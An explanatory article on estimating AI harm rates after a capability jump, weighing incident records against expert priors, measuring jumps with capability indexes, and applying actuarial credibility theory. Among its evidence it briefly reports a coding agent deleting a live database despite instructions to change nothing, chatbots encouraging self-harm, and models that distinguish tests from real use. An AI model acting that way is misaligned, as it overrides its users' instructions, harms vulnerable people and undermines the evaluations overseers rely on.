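# Weighting past incident data against expert judgment after a jump in AI capabilities

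## What does a risk estimator lose when AI capabilities jump?

AI risk estimation means quantifying the harm that AI systems may cause. Insurers use these estimates to set premiums, regulators to decide which systems need controls, and AI developers to decide whether to release a new model. The field takes its definition of risk from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of their outcomes. In the paper, a hazard is the source of a risk, and a harm is the damage that actually happens.

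Risk estimators rely mainly on the incident record and expert belief. The incident record is a dated list of harmful events of a given kind, with the period and amount of use it covers. Statisticians express expert belief as a prior, which is the probability distribution for the harm rate (the expected number of such incidents per year) that someone holds before counting the new data. In a stable field, expert belief and the record tend to agree because the experts learned much of what they know from the record.

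A capability jump is an advance in AI capabilities well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. Afterward, past incident data describe systems that are no longer the strongest in use, and experts have little experience with the new ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the policy side of this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

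After a jump in AI capabilities, a risk estimator can no longer assume that the process that produced past incidents will also produce future ones. Nearly all the statistical value of an incident record depends on that assumption.

### Counting rare events

Nobody observes a harm rate directly. People observe counts, and counts scatter around the rate by chance. The standard model of that scatter is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents happen independently of one another and that the rate stays the same throughout the period. If the rate is λ incidents a year and someone watches for t years, then

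P(exactly k incidents) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

Here λt is the expected count, e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k−1) × … × 1. At a rate of two incidents a year, the formula gives a 13.5% chance of a year with none and about a 5% chance of a year with five or more. So a year with no incidents is weak evidence that the risk has fallen, and even a year with five is only moderate evidence that it has risen.

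Some AI data fit the Poisson model well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counted incidents involving autonomous vehicles month by month. The average was 0.62 a month, and 57% of months had none, close to the 54% that a Poisson model with that average predicts. The incidents became more frequent over time when sorted by the date of the event, but less frequent when sorted by the date of the report.

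Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions for general-purpose AI. When one flawed model underlies hundreds of products, incidents cluster and the counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. For this reason, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which checks an expert ranking of security risks against a large set of incidents, uses the negative binomial distribution, which is related to the Poisson but allows more spread.

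Incident counts also rise when people use a technology more. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure, the denominator of an incident rate, as "the opportunity for harm to occur". An estimator might measure it in users, deployments or years observed. The researchers estimate that US users' conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published numbers for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty, the explanation that use had grown and harm per use had fallen got a weight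 of only 59%.

A capability jump could break the other Poisson assumption, that the rate is constant. Statisticians call the date when the process generating the data changes a change point. Each extra year of data makes the estimated rate more precise if there has been no change point, but data from before a change point only improves the estimate of the old rate, which no longer applies.

### From a capability to a harm

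A jump in AI capabilities does not necessarily produce a change point in harm, because several steps separate the two. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes these steps. A developer builds a system with some capability, the system becomes available to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use succeeds and causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. The paper's example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. The capability is a general-purpose model's ability to write such messages, the initial harm is the criminal's access to a company's files, and the further damage might be the sale of weapons designs to a foreign state. People can intervene at each step after the system is built. For example, a company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, train staff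 to spot the messages, limit who may open sensitive files, or plant false documents among the real ones.

The later links can change the harm rate a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals send 1,000 such attacks a year against a group of firms and one in 500 gets through, causing two break-ins a year. A new model then lets the criminals send 4,000. If the same share gets through, there will be eight break-ins. If the firms use the same model to screen their mail and only one in 2,000 gets through, there will still be two. If the developer instead gives the model only to the firms at first, the criminals still send 1,000, perhaps one in 1,000 gets through, and there will be one break-in a year.

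In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The company at first restricted access so that defenders could patch their systems, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026). *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats raw capability as neutral because a system that detects threats better can usually attack better too, and how it spreads helps to decide which use prevails. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

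*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls model capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". An estimator who infers a higher harm rate directly from a higher test score assumes that access, use and defence stay the same. One who leaves the rate unchanged after a jump assumes that changes in those factors will fully offset the new capabilities. A test score can't settle either assumption, because both are about people and institutions.

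The incident record shows some changes in harm much better than others. A change in the rate of incidents is the easiest to detect, because enough new incidents will eventually reveal it. Severity can change without changing the count. If two incidents a year cost $10 million each instead of $1 million, the annual loss rises from $2 million to $20 million, but a list of incident dates looks the same.

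The rate and severity of incidents can move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI models roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew about four and a half times a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. Over a similar period, the worst cases became much worse. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over tens of millions of dollars in contracts that it blamed on false claims in AI search results, and families were bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues call the usage data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and the evidence on severity is weaker still because it consists of a few prominent legal cases.

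A jump in capabilities can also make possible a kind of harm that has no past record. In July 2025, a coding agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running commands) on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live company database after repeated instructions to change nothing. Records from the years before agents had such access contain no event of this kind, but that is very weak evidence that the rate is low now. Five years without an incident would normally put an upper limit on the rate, because at 0.6 incidents a year the chance of five empty years would be only 5%. That calculation assumes that incidents were possible throughout the five years. If no system could have caused the harm then, the record sets no upper limit.

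### What each kind of evidence misses

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, sort the evidence into experimental, historical and expert.

Experiments include benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), simulated attacks, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. After a jump, experiments can provide evidence quickly because developers can run them before releasing a model. But they cover only the start of the chain from capability to harm. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks as good indicators of whether a capability exists but poor indicators of how likely or how damaging its use would be. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and what happens after release. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go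 unnoticed.

Incident records come at the end of the chain, so they already reflect the effects of access, misuse and defence, which no laboratory test can match. But they arrive late and include only what somebody noticed and published. The same study of self-harm conversations compares an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 with two matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from news reports. The coverage is also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, finds the method biased towards sudden and legally visible events, so harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are rarely recorded.

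Incident counts also depend on what a catalogue includes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents, but only 184 involved actual harm. Researchers' demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities made up 285 of the records and only 5 of the cases of harm. A burst of security research could therefore double the size of such a catalogue without any increase in the number of people hurt. The registry has no figures for how many agents were running, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly warn against using it to compute failure rates.

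A steady bias in incident reporting cancels out when an estimator compares one period with another, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on this. The comparison is least safe just after a jump, when journalists and researchers have new reasons to look for incidents and reporting is likely to change.

Experts can reason about the whole chain of events that could lead to harm, including steps that have not yet occurred, and can give an estimate the day a model appears. But gathering their judgments properly takes time and money, and those judgments are prone to biases such as giving too much weight to a recent, vivid failure. They are also not fully independent of past data. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on, so a capability jump that makes the incident record less reliable also makes expert judgment less reliable.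 Touzet and colleagues recommend treating expert estimates as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that an estimator revises by a fixed rule as evaluations and incidents come in.

### A worked case

Past data, expert judgment and new data can give different incident rates, as an invented example shows. In the five years before a capability jump, there were 10 serious incidents of some kind, or 2 a year. Experts expect 8 a year after the jump, but they are far from sure. Their prior is a gamma distribution, one of a family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative, with shape 2 and rate 0.25 years. Its mean is 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8, and 90% of its probability lies between about 1.4 and 19 incidents a year. In the first six months after the jump, 2 incidents occur, or 4 a year. The example measures exposure only in time, as if the amount of use had stayed level.

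| Basis | Harm rate per year | Expected incidents in six months | Chance of exactly 2 in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record before the jump | 2 | 1 | 18% |
| Experts' mean | 8 | 4 | 15% |
| First six months after it | 4 | 2 | 27% |

The new data are far too sparse to serve as a compromise between past incident data and expert judgment, though they look like one. Two incidents in six months are compatible, at the 95% level, with any true rate from about 0.5 to 14 a year.

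After a jump in capabilities, an estimator can make two opposite mistakes. The first is to keep using the old rate of 2 incidents a year when the true rate has risen to 8. An insurer who does this collects a quarter of the premium needed to cover the claims, and a regulator sees no reason to act until the incidents have piled up. The second is to discard the old record and move to 8 when the rate is still 2. The insurer then charges four times too much, and the regulator restricts a system whose danger has not changed. The estimator also loses precision by discarding a record that still applies. The record's ten incidents place the rate between about 1.0 and 3.7 a year with 95% confidence, while the new range is 1.4 to 19.

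The two incidents do little to show which mistake is more likely. If the rate is still 2 a year, the chance of seeing two or more incidents in six months is 26%. If it is 8 a year, the chance of seeing two or fewer is 24%. Someone who believed either rate before the jump could reasonably still believe it after seeing the new count.

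## Have AI capabilities jumped, and by how much?

The worked case assumes that a jump happened. In practice, someone has to show this from test scores. The size they find depends on the scale they use to compare models, the trend they fit to earlier scores and, for some methods, the date when they assume the trend changed.

### Years of earlier progress

The usual unit is time. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the research group went on updating until 2020, a discontinuity is progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. Its size is how many years early the progress came:

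jump = (new value − value the trend predicted) ÷ yearly progress on the old trend

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, which would put it at 610 today. If a new invention reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, a jump equal to 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives, and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and at least a century in 15. (*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary for the same group, counts 37 trends.) Some of these jumps have little early data behind them. The researchers found 88 jumps in all but judged only 20 to be clear breaks from a well-formed trend. Of those 20, 14 were also a century or more in size, and they came from ten events. Even these counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers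 looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. The two AI trends in the set, chess program ratings and image-recognition error rates, showed no jump of even ten years, though the image comparison had only two earlier years of data.

The study also shows that the number of jumps can depend heavily on the shape of the assumed trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876 relative to linear or exponential growth, but none relative to a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential. A jump in a technology may also not show up in the harm it affects. The researchers found no break of more than ten years in the trend of American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived.

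### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

A ten-year threshold is sensible for warships, but researchers measure jumps in AI capabilities in months. Anthropic's attempt to measure one in April 2026 shows how hard this is with such a short history.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that came out with the model, introduced a test for a change of pace. The first step is to get many models onto one scale. Anthropic had scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, but no model had taken them all, so an average would depend on which tests a model happened to take. Item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers, gets round this by giving every model an ability and every test a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form,

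P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the scores. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty has an even chance of success on it. Anthropic adapted the method from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and added its own unpublished benchmarks. It calls the result the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

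For the second step, Anthropic took only the models that had raised its own record, plotted their scores against time and fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen breakpoint. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

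The spread is mostly arithmetic. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a line that had been rising 13.6 points a year, which makes it about five months ahead of trend. If the last model before the break sat on the old line, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend ÷ months since the breakpoint)

The five-month lead does not depend on when the break came, but the ratio does. It is 1.4 if the break came a year earlier, 1.8 if it came six months earlier and 3.5 if it came two months earlier. Anthropic's own ratios differ a little because it fits its lines to all the points, but they follow the same pattern. A ratio near 4 mainly reflects how soon Mythos Preview followed the model before it.

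Estimates of the jump depend on the benchmarks used. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable set could overstate or understate the model's capabilities. Most of the tests were also too easy for the model, so few could help measure its score precisely. Anthropic checked its results by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it appeared. It concluded that the upward bend was real but its size was not stable. It attributed the bend to advances by human researchers, and so decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

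Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, favours a single upward shift in the trend over a steeper slope. In the September version of the index, Claude Mythos 5, from June, scores 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0. That gain of 2.5 points in about 12 weeks is equivalent to about 11 points a year, close to the old slope. But the 95% interval around each score is 9 to 11 points wide. The models share many benchmarks, so some of the error probably cancels in the comparison, but the gain is still too small to establish the slope.

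Someone collecting new incidents needs to know whether the jump was a single shift or a lasting change in pace. After a single shift, the first six months of incidents come from systems that improved by six months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace has doubled, those systems improved by a year's worth. Some of the evidence from the 2 incidents in the worked case would then come from systems that much stronger ones had already overtaken, and the new record would go out of date nearly as fast as it grew. Lasting changes in pace have happened before. AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press.

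### Seven months ahead in hacking

General indexes average over many skills, but Mythos Preview caused the most alarm with its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures that skill directly. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index by a similar method and fits a straight trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

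Sceptics had pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on many tests, and Epoch AI found two reasons. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Several older benchmarks also left so little room at the top that a better model could not score noticeably higher. Newer, harder tests separated the two models, but they also require judgment calls. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws. Its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Any ceiling from 50% up would have given a similar result.

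In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated computer network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI's index leaves out this result because the institute did not report Mythos Preview's average progress through the attack, which the index requires. A pass-or-fail result like this is poor evidence of a broken trend, because a model that is already close to succeeding may need only a modest gain to start succeeding sometimes. It may still be the more useful number for an estimator, because a real attack also either succeeds or fails. However, Anthropic notes that test networks of this kind lack many features of real ones, such as defensive tools, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do against real networks.

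Nearly all the benchmarks in the index test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and only one deals explicitly with defence. The 7-month figure therefore measures exploit writing. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for it that wasn't already saturated. Reported vulnerabilities did rise steeply after April, but so did spending on the search, and Anthropic's programme for defenders alone offered up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that earlier AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, which suggests a smaller advance. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mostly wasted less of the defenders' time.

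A capability jump measured in months can't be converted directly into a harm rate, but it can help check expert estimates. Suppose a harm rate had been doubling every year as models improved. A model 7 months ahead of trend would then multiply the rate by 2^(7/12), or about 1.5, which in the worked case takes it from 2 incidents a year to 3. Even a jump of 13 months would take it to just over 4. Experts who expect 8 must therefore have some other reason, for example that the model has crossed a threshold below which attacks of this kind mostly failed, or that use will spread quickly. They may well be right, but an estimator should ask them for that reason separately because it doesn't follow from the size of the jump.

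### Disputes about the yardstick

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, gave models 228 software tasks and recorded how long skilled people took to complete each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that this length has grown exponentially since 2019, at first doubling about every seven months.

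To get a horizon from the results, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the model's ability, and β is how fast p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 50% gives a horizon of 2^(α/β) minutes. The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

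That assumption fails for some task lengths, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) showed in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems, replacing log₂(t) with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that AI systems found half-hour tasks hardly harder than two-minute ones. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both tenfold increases look the same size on METR's chart.

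This has little effect on the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities instead of their horizons and rescaled them, the points fell almost exactly on METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its published horizons behave more like a general ability score than like literal minutes. The strongest models are the least affected because their horizons are far above 30 minutes, where the old and new methods nearly agree.

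The bigger problem for 2026 is that METR ran out of long tasks. Its longest take a person about 30 hours, and its chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. *AI Is Building Itself*, which draws on Anthropic's figures, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours and Mythos Preview one of at least 16 hours. METR described 16 hours as the upper end of what it could measure, so the Mythos figure is only a lower bound and we can't tell from it how large the jump was.

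A more radical objection is that the growth was never exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve minimises the error in the horizon itself, so a few recent models with long horizons almost entirely determine its fit. The comparison favours the S-curve by construction, and Ge and colleagues say that it is not a fair one.

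Results from newer models rule out a simple S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025. Such a curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The best models of early 2025 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, so the curve should level off at a few hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, could handle tasks of 12 hours.

The paper also contains a more careful model, in which base capabilities and trained reasoning each follow an S-curve and the two multiply. It puts the turning point for reasoning at June 2026 and diverges from METR's forecast only in July, two months after METR's chart ends. Other evidence from the second half of 2026 counts against the model, since the pace of Anthropic's models shows no levelling. Ge and colleagues had allowed for this, saying that a new breakthrough would keep growth going. That makes their model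 hard to refute, but also of little use for predicting when a jump will come.

### The pace by late 2026

METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining progress inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That drop may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were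 too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The single shift that Anthropic described in September seems too small to explain METR's result. A one-off gain of five months, spread over the year since October 2025, gives a ratio of about 1.4. To reach 1.9, Anthropic's models must have gained about another six months on the old trend. METR also reviewed data on unreleased models, which may explain part of the difference. It suspects that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

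The main estimates are easier to compare in months. Applying the slope formula above in reverse over the year since October 2025 converts METR's two ratios to months.

| Estimate | Slope ratio | Months ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.3 | about 5 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview | none given | about 7 (3 to 13) |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, GPT-5.5 | none given | about 3 (1 to 5) |
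| METR, Anthropic's models, October 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | about 11 (6 to 22) |
| METR, all developers, October 2026 | 1.4 | about 5 |

The April jump in exploit writing is the best measured of these. Its interval stays above zero, measuring it doesn't require guessing when the trend broke, and several organisations built the tests behind it. The size of Anthropic's general jump, about five months, is also fairly well supported, though it rests mostly on the company's own benchmarks. The claim that progress is now permanently faster is much weaker, because it depends on the choice of breakpoint, on which developers are counted and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. An estimator can reasonably treat April 2026 as a candidate change point for harm from hacking. For other kinds of harm, the tests don't identify a date, so the estimator will have to allow for a change at an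 unknown time.

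## How does credibility theory divide the weight between data and a prior estimate?

An estimator who takes April 2026 as the change point for harm from hacking has a few months of new incidents and an expert estimate, and must decide how far to trust each. Insurers have worked on this problem for more than a century. Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, call their answer credibility theory. It combines the two figures in a weighted average:

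estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

Z is the credibility weight, the share between 0 and 1 that goes to the data. The hard part is choosing it.

### One machine shop and all the others

The problem of weighing data against a prior estimate came up in insurance for workplace injuries. Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) illustrates it with a machine shop. An insurer that knows nothing else about the shop should charge the average rate for machine shops. But the shop's own accident record usually differs from the average, and if the shop is large, its record may be the better guide. Life insurers do not have this problem because each customer dies only once, and fire insurers had hardly met it because fires are so rare that one building's record is weak evidence.

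Whitney worked out which way each factor should shift the weight before doing any mathematics. A bigger shop's own record deserves more weight. If machine shops are all much alike, an odd record is probably luck, so the class average deserves more weight. The average also deserves more weight if it is based on plenty of data. A more dangerous trade produces more accidents, which makes both the shop's record and the class average more reliable, so the effect of danger on the weights isn't obvious.

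Like a newly opened shop, AI systems have only a short record of their own after a capability jump, and the experts' estimate takes the place of the class average.

### Full credibility and the square-root rule

The older of the two classical methods, which actuaries now call limited fluctuation credibility, starts by calculating how much data an insurer would need to ignore the prior estimate. In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914), Mowbray called a rate dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen margin of the true rate.

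The usual standard is a 90% chance that the number of claims falls within 5% of the number expected. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter, derive the number of claims this takes. If the insurer expects n claims and they follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of the count is also n, so its standard deviation is √n. For large n the distribution is close to a normal curve, which has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The margin of 5% must therefore equal 1.645 standard deviations:

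0.05 × n = 1.645 × √n, so n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

With 1,082 claims or more, the data get full credibility and Z is 1. With fewer, actuaries use the square-root rule. The standard deviation of a rate estimated from n claims is proportional to 1/√n. Multiplying the observed rate by Z shrinks its random error by the same factor, and the rule picks the Z that brings the error down to what it would be with 1,082 claims:

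Z ÷ √n = 1 ÷ √1,082, so Z = √(n ÷ 1,082)

In the worked case, the 10 incidents from before the jump get a weight of √(10 ÷ 1,082), or about 10%. If the other 90% goes to the experts' figure of 8 a year, the estimate is 7.4 a year. The 2 incidents after the jump get a weight of about 4%. At 2 incidents a year, the old record would need 541 years to reach full credibility.

The standard is even higher for many kinds of harm. When incidents cluster, the variance of the count exceeds its mean, and OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* multiplies the standard by the ratio of variance to mean, so an estimator needs 2,164 incidents if the variance is twice the mean. Costs are harder to estimate than counts because claims vary in size as well as number. In one of Mahler and Dean's examples, the standard deviation of a claim's size is twice its mean, and the standard rises to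 5,410 claims. Rare harms also need far more exposure to produce the same number of claims. With illustrative accident rates and a 10% margin, Mowbray found that about 4,600 workers were enough to estimate the rate of temporary disability, but estimating the rate of deaths took about 448,000.

The main weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the margin and the probability. Mahler and Dean's table of possible standards runs from 18 claims to more than 151,000. The lowest requires an 80% chance of being within 30%. It would give the 10 old incidents a weight of 75% instead of 10%, and the estimate would fall from 7.4 to 3.5 a year. Longley-Cook admitted in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962) that the choice of standard was arbitrary. He valued the standard mainly because it let insurers revise many rates consistently, and he warned that too high a standard would make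 premiums slow to respond when accident conditions changed. Someone estimating a single AI harm rate gains little from consistency, and a slow response to changed conditions is a serious risk.

The other weakness is that Z depends only on the amount of data, so a careful prior and a wild guess get the same weight. Longley-Cook pointed out that when new data are scarce, the old rate usually rests on scarce data too, and the square-root rule then probably gives the new data too little weight. Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, limit both weights. The maximum for Z falls as the data get noisier, and the maximum for 1 − Z, the prior's weight, falls as the prior gets less certain. Sometimes the two maximums add up to less than 1, so no weighted average meets the standard. Baron and colleagues expect this for a totally new type of event,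 with few data and little past experience.

In the worked case, the 2 new incidents can carry at most about 4% of the weight at the usual standard. The experts' prior has a standard deviation of 5.7 around its mean of 8, so it can also carry only about 4%. That leaves more than 90% of the weight unassigned. An estimator would have to widen the margin from 5% to about 58% before any combination of the two met the standard. The wide margin fairly reflects how little anyone knows at this point, but an insurer still has to set a price.

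### Variance within and between

The later method drops the idea of sufficient data and looks for the Z that makes the expected squared error of the estimate as small as possible. In 1967 Bühlmann, in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived it without assuming any particular distribution:

Z = n ÷ (n + K), where K = variance within a risk ÷ variance between risks

Here n is the number of periods observed, such as years. The variance within a risk is how much one customer's results vary by chance around that customer's true average, and the variance between risks is how much the true averages vary across the class. K is large when results are noisy, which gives the class average more weight, and small when customers differ a lot, which gives the customer's own record more. Z approaches 1 as the record grows but never reaches it, so the prior estimate always keeps some weight.

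Mahler and Dean explain the formula with 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. A friend picks one at random, rolls it and reports the result, and you have to predict the next roll of the same die. The average roll across all the dice is 3. The variance within a die averages 2.15, and the variance between the dice's true means is 0.45, so K is about 4.8. One roll gets a weight of 1 ÷ 5.8, or 17%, and ten rolls would get 68%.

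The same dice show a limit of the method. If the first roll is an 8, the formula predicts 3.9 for the next one. But only an eight-sided die can roll an 8, so the right prediction is 4.5. Bühlmann's formula gives the best weighted average, but a weighted average can't make full use of an observation that rules out most of the possibilities. So when a single AI incident proves that a kind of harm is possible, an estimator should revise the prior itself instead of averaging in one more event.

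Bühlmann's version assumes that every period has the same exposure. The Bühlmann–Straub version lets exposure vary by replacing n with m, the total exposure. In an OpenActTexts example, a company had 9 vehicles in the first year, 12 in the second and 15 in the third, and made 5, 4 and 4 claims in those years. Its total was 13 claims in 36 vehicle-years, or 0.36 per vehicle-year. The mean across all such companies is 0.5 and K is 10 vehicle-years, so Z is 36 ÷ (36 + 10), or 78%. The estimate is therefore 0.39 claims per vehicle-year, or about 7 claims for the 18 vehicles the company runs in its fourth year.

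For AI, the vehicles are users or deployments, whose number can change much faster than a company's fleet.

### The experts' estimate as three months of data

For incident counts there is a version in which the weighted average is also the exact Bayesian answer. It combines the Poisson distribution with a gamma prior, the kind that the experts in the worked case hold. A gamma prior with shape α and rate β gives each possible harm rate λ a probability density proportional to

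λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

If k incidents occur in t years, the Poisson formula makes the probability of that count proportional to λ^k × e^(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

λ^(α+k−1) × e^(−(β+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape α + k and rate β + t. So the estimator only has to add the incidents to the shape and the years to the rate. The mean of the new distribution is

(α + k) ÷ (β + t) = Z × (k ÷ t) + (1 − Z) × (α ÷ β), where Z = t ÷ (t + β)

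This is Bühlmann's formula with K equal to β. The variance of a Poisson count equals its rate, so the variance within is on average α/β. The variance between is the variance of the prior, α/β². K is the first divided by the second, which is β.

The experts' prior has shape 2 and rate 0.25 years, so their opinion has the same force as having watched the new systems for three months and seen 2 incidents. The real data are 2 incidents in six months. Z is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds, and the estimate is

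(2 + 2) ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) = 5.3 incidents a year

The 90% range narrows from 1.4–19 to 1.8–10.3. This calculation leaves out the ten incidents from before the jump, which is the most extreme form of discounting. After a full year of data, Z would be 80%.

The estimate depends heavily on how sure the experts are. In the table, only the width of their range changes, while their mean stays at 8 and the data stay at 2 incidents in six months.

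| Experts' 90% range | Equivalent observation | Z | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 24 | 1.5 months | 80% | 4.8 |
| 1.4 to 19 (the worked case) | 3 months | 67% | 5.3 |
| 2.7 to 16 | 6 months | 50% | 6.0 |
| 4.0 to 13 | 12 months | 33% | 6.7 |

Analysts can usefully ask experts whether their judgment should count as much as three months of observation or a year. Many people find this easier to answer than specifying the shape of a gamma distribution, though experts may not know how good their own judgment is.

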